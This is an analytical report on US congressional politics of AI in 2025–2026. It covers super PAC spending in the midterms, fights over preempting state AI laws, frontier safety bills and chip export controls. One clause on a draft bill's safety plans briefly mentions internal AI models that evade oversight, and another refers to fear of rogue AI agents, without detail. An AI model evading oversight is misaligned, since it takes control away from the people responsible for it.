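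The comparison covers only lower houses, so it leaves out US senators such as Hawley, Warren and Sanders. Its data also end before the summer of 2026, and speeches about jobs are weak evidence of views on catastrophic risk.

Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were somewhat more favorable to AI than opposition parties, even after accounting for ideology, country and year. They do not claim that taking office causes the difference. If it does, a Democratic president elected in 2028 might be less keen on restraining AI than today's congressional Democrats, and Republicans in opposition might be keener on it than they are now.

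### The money in the midterms

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the new Congress through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Another, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Both support candidates from both parties. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

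The largest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is little evidence that voters opposed it.

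After the primaries, the AI groups mostly stayed out of close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analyzed federal spending records a few days before the election and found that only 5 percent of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats that its candidates would have won anyway.

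Combining AI and cryptocurrency spending can overstate the AI industry's losses. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the two industries' side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, after spending $74.7 million on those nine. More than $64 million of that was crypto money in the Ohio Senate race, where Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted. By White's figures, AI groups spent only about $7 million in the nine races, more than half of it in South Carolina.

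South Carolina offers the best evidence of a backlash against AI. Darline Graham, the Republican incumbent, lost her Senate seat to Annie Andrews, whose advertisements called Graham "Data Center Darline". Estimates of the AI money behind Graham range from White's $4.1 million to Stan's $4.8 million. The advertisements linked data centers to Trump and the cost of living, so the result does not show how many votes AI itself changed.

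### Did boosters lose because of AI?

Newsweek reported that boosters were the most likely to lose. In the House, 13 of the 15 defeated Republican incumbents had booster scores. For the Senate, it gave the share as "two of the five", or 60 percent, but two of five is 40 percent. The 60 percent figure is correct only if Graham counts as a booster because of her donors instead of her record. Ashley Hinson of Iowa, one of the two Senate boosters it named, was a House member running for an open seat, not a defeated senator.

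The bigger problem is that Newsweek doesn't report how many boosters won. Suppose 70 percent of House Republicans are boosters, roughly the share NOTUS called positive. If AI made no difference and 15 Republicans lost at random, 10 or 11 of them would be boosters on average, and 13 or more would be boosters about one time in eight. If the share were 85 percent, the expected number would be almost exactly 13. The result is therefore compatible with an AI backlash but provides little evidence for one.

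It was also a very good year for Democrats. Voters were angry about prices and corruption, and the Republicans who lost were mostly in competitive seats. A fair test would check whether boosters lost more ground than other Republicans in districts with similar voting histories. A rougher test is already possible because Public First also backed Republicans. If voters had punished candidates mainly for their views on AI, the Republicans backed by the safety side should have done better. But most Republicans supported by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally of the closest races that Stan cites. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the swing toward Democrats also hurt the Republicans it had backed.

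The safety side had some successes. Public First spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado, an AI booster who lost to Manny Rutinel. It also spent $263,000 in the primary supporting Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a China hawk who cosponsored the Senate chip bill and held his seat. Ricketts had far more help from crypto groups, so his win is weak evidence about AI as an issue, but the spending is a small example of a safety group backing a hawk.

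Ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think because they have no party label. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 such measures, Stan reports. These votes were presumably held in places where the issue was already contentious, so they don't show how the rest of the country would vote. But a bad year for Republicans can't easily explain such a lopsided result. Democratic campaigns and their allies evidently saw data centers as a strong issue too, since they spent $140 million on advertisements against them, according to Newsweek.

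That success could draw politicians toward what people worried about catastrophe would consider the wrong kind of safety. Before the election, Republicans tried to calm the backlash with the Ratepayer Protection Act, sponsored by Husted, which would have kept households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. The bill failed to pass and Husted lost, but it shows what a party offers when voters' main complaint about AI is their electricity bills. A member could vote for such a bill, claim to have stood up to the industry, and never take a position on testing frontier models.

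Some members want to go further. In December, House Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran announced a caucus on the safety risks of advanced AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, doubts that Congress will "ever bite the hand that feeds it". The midterms gave members less reason to fear the industry, since its money failed to save Graham and Husted. But most of the seats where Leading the Future spent its general election money were safe, and the people it supported there will vote on AI bills for the next two years.

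## Blocking a law and writing one: the fight over state AI rules

Since May 2025, AI boosters in Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. Each time, a coalition of Democrats and populist and religious conservatives has blocked them in Congress. This coalition has not managed to pass a federal law on frontier models, even after the alarming incidents of summer 2026.

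### Ten years, five years, nothing

The House Commerce Committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in May 2025 as part of Trump's tax and spending bill, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). Republicans picked that bill because Democrats couldn't filibuster it. But Senate rules let members strike any provision with no real effect on spending or taxes from a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban so that states could use a $500 million AI infrastructure fund only if they didn't regulate AI, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported.

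Opponents objected to the ban for different reasons. Many Democrats thought it would wipe out consumer and civil rights protections with nothing to replace them. Populists such as Hawley and Bannon saw it as a gift to Big Tech, and Republicans in state government wanted to keep their power to legislate. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about its effects on children and musicians. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 against using AI to imitate an artist's voice.

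Cruz tried to win Blackburn over by cutting the ban to five years and exempting some laws on child safety and artists' likenesses, as long as they didn't burden AI too heavily. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the compromise "does nothing to protect kids or consumers". She warned that it could still block state rules on the algorithms that online platforms use on children, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

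Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. She told Axios (2025) that until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". So she did not object to preemption itself, only to preemption before Congress had passed those federal protections.

On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

### What the 99–1 vote measured

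Opponents needed only 51 votes to remove the ban, which meant four Republicans if all 47 Democrats voted to remove it. Once Blackburn had changed sides and the ban was clearly going to lose, senators who liked it gained nothing by defending it, and doing so would have given future election rivals good material for a campaign ad. Cruz himself voted to remove it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

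The number of senators who firmly opposed the ban could therefore have been anywhere from about 51 to 99. It is also hard to tell from the vote what they would have accepted instead. Blackburn had been willing to accept a five-year ban only days earlier, while many Democrats opposed a ban of any length. They voted the same way because the only choice before them was whether to delete a paragraph.

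The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that by the end of the year Cruz was circulating new preemption language with House Majority Leader Steve Scalise. This suggests he did not think 99 senators opposed him on principle.

### The defense bill and Trump's order

Cruz, Scalise and the White House next tried to override state AI laws through the annual defense bill. Sacks led a late push for this, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, and Trump argued that state rules would hurt America in its competition with China. But the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push* reported that lawmakers worried that blocking state rules without setting national ones would let deepfakes and AI scams spread unchecked. Overriding state AI laws also has no obvious military purpose, unlike a chip ban.

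On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but said Republican leaders were still looking for another, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Hawley called the provision "terrible" and said it should stay out of the bill.

*AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025), published in the religious conservative outlet The Washington Stand, credited a coalition of Republicans with defeating the moratorium. Those Republicans did divide their party, but Democrats also had enough senators to block the defense bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* concluded that Congress would not pass preemption without a meaningful federal standard. Two defeats in about five months are good evidence for that view.

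On December 11, Trump instead signed an executive order directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also directed Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, to recommend a federal law that would preempt the state laws. *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that DeSantis and Hawley objected.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. Congress has passed no general AI law that state laws could conflict with. The order may still have discouraged some states, since defending a lawsuit is expensive. But six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

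In recommendations published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and left many of the details open. *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how lobbyists on both sides then tried to fill them in. Nathan Leamer, who runs the pro-industry group Build American AI, said child protections were the only way to win child safety advocates over to preemption. He called the protections good policy and "smart politics".

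Janet Vestal Kelly, who leads the new child safety group Alliance for a Better Future, called the framework "an excellent start" and liked its support for age verification. Other child safety advocates complained that it made parents, rather than the companies, responsible for protecting children.

### The rising price of preemption

After each defeat, supporters of preemption generally had to offer more in return.

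| Proposal | What states would lose | What Congress would offer |
|---|---|---|
| House committee, May 2025 | Enforcement of AI laws for ten years | No new federal safety rules |
| Cruz–Blackburn, June 2025 | The same for five years, with exemptions | Room for some state laws on children and artists |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | Power to regulate AI | No meaningful federal standard |
| White House, March 2026 | Laws that conflict with a light national standard | Some child protections |
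| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Audits, public safety plans and fines |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A legal duty of care and power to block unsafe models |

Skeptics therefore got better offers by blocking bad ones. The growing number of state laws probably helped too, because companies that face more sets of rules have more to gain from a single set. Fear of rogue AI agents had also grown by September, so blocking explains only part of the change.

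Even if boosters offer a stronger federal law, skeptics might still reject it. Suppose we score the strength of a federal law from 0 to 10, and boosters will accept up to a 5 in exchange for permanently ending state regulation. Skeptics want at least a 3 to replace existing state laws, and another 3 for giving up the power to pass stronger ones later. Since skeptics need at least a 6, the two sides can't agree on a law.

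If preemption expires after three years, skeptics give up less and might settle for a 4, but boosters also gain less. The two sides can make a deal if boosters would still accept a 4.5, but not if three years of uniform rules are worth only a 3 to them. An expiration date helps only if it reduces the skeptics' losses by more than it reduces the boosters' gains.

Waiting has a similar problem. Each new state law makes uniform rules more valuable to companies, but it also gives skeptics more to lose.

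### Have three kinds of conservatives formed an alliance?

Tim Estes runs AngelQ, a company that uses AI to make the internet safer for children. In January 2026, he told Mitchell that pro-family conservatives had allied with both the populists and the national security conservatives against what he called the "tech accelerationist crowd". He thought the three groups made up at least 80 percent of Trump's base.

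Blackburn, Hawley and Bannon all fought the moratorium on state AI rules, and conservative family groups worked against preemption alongside populists. But they were never enough on their own. In July 2025, Democrats could supply 47 of the 51 votes needed to remove the moratorium.

There is less evidence that security conservatives belonged to the alliance. Two of the three people Mitchell quotes on the security side are Hawley and Bannon, who are also populists, so Estes's three groups overlap. The third is Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, who wanted to hold AI companies accountable but warned against regulating so much that America lost to China. In the preemption fights, boosters were the ones who relied on the China argument. Many hawks work with populists on chip sales, but that doesn't mean they agree about state AI laws.

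Estes cited no poll for his 80 percent figure. Few Republican voters want to bar states from regulating AI, but people who dislike preemption are not necessarily part of an alliance against it.

Estes also suggested testing the alliance with Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, which he thought everyone in Trump's coalition except its Big Tech donors could support. The bill would create one federal rulebook for AI, with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". Blackburn said Trump had asked her to introduce it.

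That summer, Trump met with Blackburn and Cruz but did not endorse her package. Cruz doubted that it could pass the Senate, though he reportedly agreed to back it later. He had considered holding a committee vote on AI bills on July 29 but had not scheduled one when IAPP reported the delay. By September he was negotiating a different bill with a Democrat.

Boosters may also be able to split the alliance, because people who mainly want to keep children away from chatbots can accept a deal that does nothing about bioweapons. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, a socially conservative group, said the White House framework would keep the support of groups like his if it included age checks and protections from chatbots. "We just have to make deals," he told Mitchell. Steinhauser's safety group, by contrast, opposed preemption even when the proposal included rules on catastrophic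 risk.

So Estes was right about an alliance that could stop bills, at least with help from Democrats, but its members have not yet agreed on a bill to pass.

### Three ways to regulate a model

The main proposals for regulating frontier models differ over who decides whether a model is safe.

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced AI models would have to take part before releasing those models. If the department asked, they would also have to hand over a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Developers that broke these rules would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

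The Energy Department could suit both hawks and skeptics. It runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it knows how to handle secrets and dangerous technology, but it is not an intelligence agency. The bill is less clear about what should happen to a dangerous model. It would fine companies that avoid the program, and the department would later have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. In their September 2026 letter asking for a vote, the two senators said "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender.

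Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan would rely more on companies and outside auditors. In June 2026 they published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main safety rules. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans that explained:

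- whether a model could cause a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage
- how the company set its thresholds for that risk
- how it protected unreleased models from theft
- how it managed the dangers of using models internally, including models that evade oversight.

Companies that broke the safety rules could owe up to $1 million a day. Outside audits would take place twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

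The attention to internal use is valuable because many of the 2026 incidents involved unreleased models. But each company would choose its own risk thresholds, and an auditor who checks whether a company followed its plan may not be able to do much about a bad plan. Safety and consumer groups made a similar objection to industry rules in their September letter to Senate leaders, insisting that the government, "not AI companies", set the standards, according to ARI's copy of the letter.

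The draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on AI model development, but not laws on how people use the models. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". ARI had already bought advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose it. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported.

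In July, the frontier safety part became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A shorter bill gives opponents fewer provisions to attack. But the FRONTIER Act overlaps with much of the three state laws, so Congress still has to decide whether companies must obey both.

The "kill switch" proposals address what happens after a model goes wrong. Solender reported that Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran would require AI companies to build a switch that lets a human turn a system off. In *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July on a House bill with a stronger power, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

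Almost nobody objects to an off switch in principle. People are more likely to argue about who may use it, especially after the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5. A switch can shut down a model running in a company's own data center, but it can't shut down copies that thieves or customers have put on other computers.

### The bill that passed committee 29–0

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a frontier AI bill, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, introduced by Obernolte and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. The committee passed three other AI bills by the same margin that day, according to its record, including one on collecting reports of AI flaws.

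H.R. 9363 would give the Commerce Department's AI testing center a permanent basis in law. The center would measure the risks of frontier models, exchange information with companies and work with foreign safety institutes, according to *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026), from Rep. Foushee's office. The committee also assigned the center to work on standards for AI agents and on how far AI can do AI research by itself. The second task matters to people who worry about recursive self-improvement, which Casar wants to ban.

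Republicans had not always liked the idea. Biden's administration created the center as the AI Safety Institute. In 2024, Cruz objected to a bill to authorize it, which he saw as an extension of Biden's approach to regulation, according to Axios (2024). He proposed replacing that bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order and anything similar.

By 2026, the Trump administration had replaced "safety" with "standards" in the center's name, and H.R. 9363 would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, presented the bill as a way to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, while Foushee's office presented it as a frontier AI safety measure. Both descriptions are accurate, and the bill is the best example so far of members from both parties supporting the same text for different reasons.

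They could do so partly because the bill requires little of companies. It authorizes a center to study and test AI, but it would not stop a company from releasing a model that tested badly. The proposed funding is $20 million a year, less than one estimate of what a company might spend testing a single frontier model. The committee also avoided the arguments most likely to divide it. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the funding "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it.

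Unanimity in committee depended partly on members agreeing not to vote on some amendments. Foushee withdrew one on child safety assessments. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said Republicans had threatened to pull a separate data center bill if she offered an amendment on its effects on communities.

A permanent center would still be useful, because a later law requiring tests would work better if the government already had people who knew how to run them. But a 29–0 vote for a research center is weak evidence of how many of those members would let it block a product.

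### Why September produced no law

In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their companies' products could threaten human existence. Cruz was already working on an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader. LaCasse (2026) reported that a resignation at Anthropic was a large part of their motivation. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators might introduce a bill within a week.

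House Speaker Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ended after Election Day. He preferred a "partnership" with AI companies, according to Gold and Wu (2026), *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. That week, the House did pass a bill that would require state regulators to consider charging data centers the full cost of new power supply.

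Johnson's opposition explains why the House did not act, but not why the Senate didn't. Thune controlled the Senate schedule and was helping to write the bill, but the senators couldn't agree on what it should say. A day after the optimistic report about their progress, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported disputes over how far the bill should go.

The September draft included a duty of care as well as the power to block models and the override of state laws, Stan reported. The duty would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. OpenAI supported the talks more than any other company, according to Gold and Wu. Anthropic, many Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself.

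Anthropic also objected to parts of the draft for a different reason. It wanted companies to disclose their systems' risks to the public, but opposed giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek or impose injunctions (orders to stop doing something), according to a Punchbowl report summarized in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Its caution about the department is understandable after the Fable 5 shutdown. A company can favor a transparent power to block unsafe models and still reject this one, but senators had to write that distinction into legal text within weeks.

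On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". Any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. None of the frontier safety bills had become law by early December.

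Solender points out that Congress still passes large bipartisan laws after crises, as it did with the gun safety law of 2022. That comparison may make the failure in September look more surprising than it was. Congress passed the gun law about a month after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, but members had been debating background checks and similar measures for decades. On AI, they were still deciding which agency should be in charge. The Senate draft gave new power to the Commerce Department, Hawley and Blumenthal preferred the Energy Department, Sanders and Casar wanted a new department, and Trump had already given the NSA a leading role.

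Agencies differ in what they know, whom they consult and how much they keep secret, so the choice of agency affects what a testing law would do. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Cantwell added her own principles on October 7, including a federal role in testing. As the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, she is in line to replace Cruz as its chair in January. She could then schedule a vote on a testing bill, but she would need about six Republican votes on the Senate floor, and the Republicans most likely to negotiate may ask for the preemption that she fought in 2025.

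## Chip export controls: where hawks and skeptics vote together

By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a law on chips, though it had not been able to agree on an AI testing law that year. Leaders of both chambers had agreed to put three bills that would keep China from getting AI hardware into the annual defense bill. Hawks and skeptics have come closer on chips than on any other issue to forming a coalition that agrees on the text of a law and has the votes to pass it.

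### Why chips are easier to control

Chips are easier to restrict than ideas, engineers or finished models because they have to be shipped and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Developers need tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model, so a government can limit how much AI a country builds by stopping a few companies from selling to it.

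A shortage of chips seems to hold Chinese developers back. FDD Action, the advocacy arm of the hawkish research group FDD, reports in *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) that Chinese tech founders have named computing power as their main constraint, ahead of money and engineers. Lin Junyang of Alibaba said that American computing resources might be 10 to 100 times as large as China's. FDD Action also cites McGuire's estimate that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028.

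### From GAIN AI to the H200 rule

The Trump administration has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it began requiring a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip there, which stopped sales. It let them resume in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue.

Banks tried to take part of this decision away from the president. His GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The bill's stated reason was that American companies had to wait "many months, if not longer" for chips, as Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025) reported. The Senate put the measure in its defense bill, which it passed 77–20 in October 2025, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex. That vote was on the whole bill, so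 it is weak evidence of how many senators cared about chips.

Nvidia lobbied against GAIN AI with the White House's support, and negotiators dropped it from the final text in December. Within days, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25 percent.

The Commerce Department put this policy into a rule in January 2026, agreeing to consider applications to sell the H200 and a similar AMD chip case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, lists the conditions: a 25 percent tariff, third-party testing, customer checks, and a cap on Chinese sales at half the volume the company sells to American customers.

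The Office of Senator Jim Banks is diplomatic in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), maintaining that the January rule incorporated GAIN AI's core principles. The volume cap partly supports this claim because it ties sales to China to sales in the United States, but a department's rule is easier to undo than a law.

Few H200s reached China. Sales there made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and Nvidia has since stopped them. McGuire's three million chips never arrived, and Beijing's discouragement of buyers probably contributed more to this than Washington's conditions did.

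### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote the first AI OVERWATCH Act. He introduced it on December 18, 2025, according to BillTrack50's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), less than two weeks after Trump's H200 announcement. Banks and Warren introduced a Senate version, S. 4456, on April 30, 2026. The bill's original cosponsors were Republicans Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, and Democrats Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire and Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada.

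The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) sorts chips by "total processing performance", roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. The H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The introduced text would treat chips for data centers as follows:

| Chip | Score | Sale to China |
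|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | About 2,400 | Needs a license, because of its fast memory |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | Needs a license |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | Forbidden |
| Any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 | 4,800 or more | Forbidden |

The rule for new chips is much stricter than the rule for old ones. It would be illegal to sell China a new chip with a third of the H200's computing power, while H200 sales could still be licensed. The ban would still allow Nvidia to sell a new chip as weak as the H20, but each sale would need a license if the chip's memory were as fast as the H20's.

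Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to approve each sale separately rather than issue blanket licenses. At least 30 days before approving a sale, it would have to send Congress the application and certify that the buyer would not help China's military, intelligence or surveillance, and that the sale would not reduce the supply for American customers. The introduced text would also cancel existing licenses and freeze new ones until two weeks after the department sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". It set no deadline for the strategy, so any delay by the department would prolong the freeze.

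The section on notice sets up no vote, so to block a sale Congress would have to pass a law within the 30 days, probably over Trump's veto. Some reports still describe the period as a chance for Congress to block a sale. The practical effect would be publicity, because officials would have to put their reasons for a sale in writing and opponents would have a month to attack them.

The ban on the best chips became shorter as the bill advanced. The April text set no end date, although two years after submitting its strategy, the department could begin redefining which chips the ban covered. In July, a news item republished as Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported that negotiators had cut a two-year ban to 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in late December 2026, the ban would end around June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office.

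The government already forbids direct sales of Blackwell chips to China, so at first the law would constrain Trump more than Nvidia, because he could no longer offer the chips to Xi in a trade deal. This matters to Democrats such as Senator Chuck Schumer, the minority leader, who said in September that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". The White House replied that Trump's controls were the strictest in modern history and that Biden had also let technology go overseas.

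### The two companion bills

The AI OVERWATCH Act would not stop smugglers or prevent China from making its own chips. Two other bills, also headed for the defense bill, address these problems.

Cotton's Chip Security Act would make companies track advanced chips after they leave the country and report any diversion or tampering. One version, filed with the House Rules Committee as an amendment to the House defense bill, covers attempts to make a tracker report a false location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42–0 in March, Roll Call reported. Because that vote concerned only chips, it is much better evidence of agreement than the Senate's vote on the 2025 defense bill.

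The MATCH Act, which Ricketts introduced with Schumer and others, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking machines to China. If they refused, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China, and the Dutch government has objected. According to Faisal, negotiators softened the bill so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being completely banned from servicing them.

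### Where the bills stood on December 5

Banks announced on July 14 that he had secured a place for his bill in the Senate's defense bill, but it was only in a manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes that senators would add during debate. That same day, Democrats voted against starting the debate because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. In *Chairman Wicker Issues Statement on the NDAA* (2026), Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, blamed Schumer for blocking a bill that "would have included" 86 more amendments, the chip measures among them.

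Schumer had helped write one of those measures, and in September he was pressing Republicans for votes on them. He evidently cared about chips, but less than about the war. Members of a coalition that crosses party lines often face this choice, because the fights that divide their parties take priority.

The House passed its defense bill in July by 216–212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate's bill stalled until after the election. By December 4, leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the three chip bills in the final version, and Scott had given the last consent they needed, but the leaders had not yet released the text. On December 5, Banks was still urging the Senate to act and described the measures as something "we're about to do", according to IANS.

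The chip bills were not yet law. Both chambers still had to pass the final text, and Trump had to sign it or Congress had to override his veto. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, said in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost any defense bill because he wanted more military spending and money for the war. In the same report, Steinhauser gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. That caution seems sensible, since GAIN AI had also looked likely to pass until negotiators removed it.

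### What each side gets

The bill gives hawks what they mainly want, less computing power for China. Warren agrees with them on that, but she also wants to weaken Nvidia, which she considers too powerful. In September, she said Congress should not let "tech billionaires like Nvidia's Jensen Huang" negotiate away export controls for their own profit. A skeptic can therefore see the bill as a victory over Big Tech even if it makes no AI system safer. Some safety advocates hope the controls will delay dangerous Chinese models, or that chip tracking will one day help enforce a treaty.

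The list of sponsors, however, suggests that the coalition relies mainly on hawks. Of the six original sponsors of the AI OVERWATCH Act, Warren is the only prominent AI skeptic. The others, including the Democrats, are better described as hawks or as mainstream members who worry about China. Hawley, who had proposed a broader ban in 2025, was not among the original six. The coalition is bipartisan, but it would probably have a majority even with very few skeptics.

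Some companies would also gain, which makes them the closest thing this coalition has to "bootleggers", who support a regulation because they profit from it. Microsoft publicly supported GAIN AI, which would have put its chip orders ahead of Chinese ones. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let approved American companies send chips without a license to data centers they control in most other countries, as long as they kept most of their computing power in the United States.

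But many technology companies, including some that compete with Chinese AI developers, opposed the bills. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, asked congressional leaders in September to leave the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill. The council argued that trackers would make foreigners distrust American products. Roll Call reported that Anthropic was a notable exception to the industry's opposition.

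The industry has some evidence for this argument. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. The tracking proposal gave Beijing an excuse to promote Chinese chips, though it may have been looking for one.

### Nvidia's lobbying

Nvidia and AMD asked the White House and senior Commerce Department officials in September 2026 to get the chip measures removed or weakened, according to Mills, who cites Politico. The companies had good access to Trump. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attended the state dinner for Xi that month, and a week later Huang was due to meet Trump and Johnson at the White House to discuss AI.

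Nvidia also had allies outside the administration. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, called in November for a defense bill that would not harm the chip industry. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China's government also opposed the measures. That opposition probably helped the measures' supporters in Washington.

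By December, Nvidia seemed to be making concessions. It announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that could track its chips for U.S. government audits. When Huang testified on December 3, Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat GAIN AI, and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?"

### How much the Huang affair mattered

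Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in mid-November 2026, after reports of a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him 11 days later. PBS News reported that Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset, and Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. House members interviewed him on December 1, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later.

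The chip bills predate the affair that Marketplace credits with reviving them. Mast introduced his bill 11 months before the affair, the House committee held its unanimous vote eight months before, and Senate leaders accepted all three bills four months before. Even the 18-month limit dates from July, before the affair.

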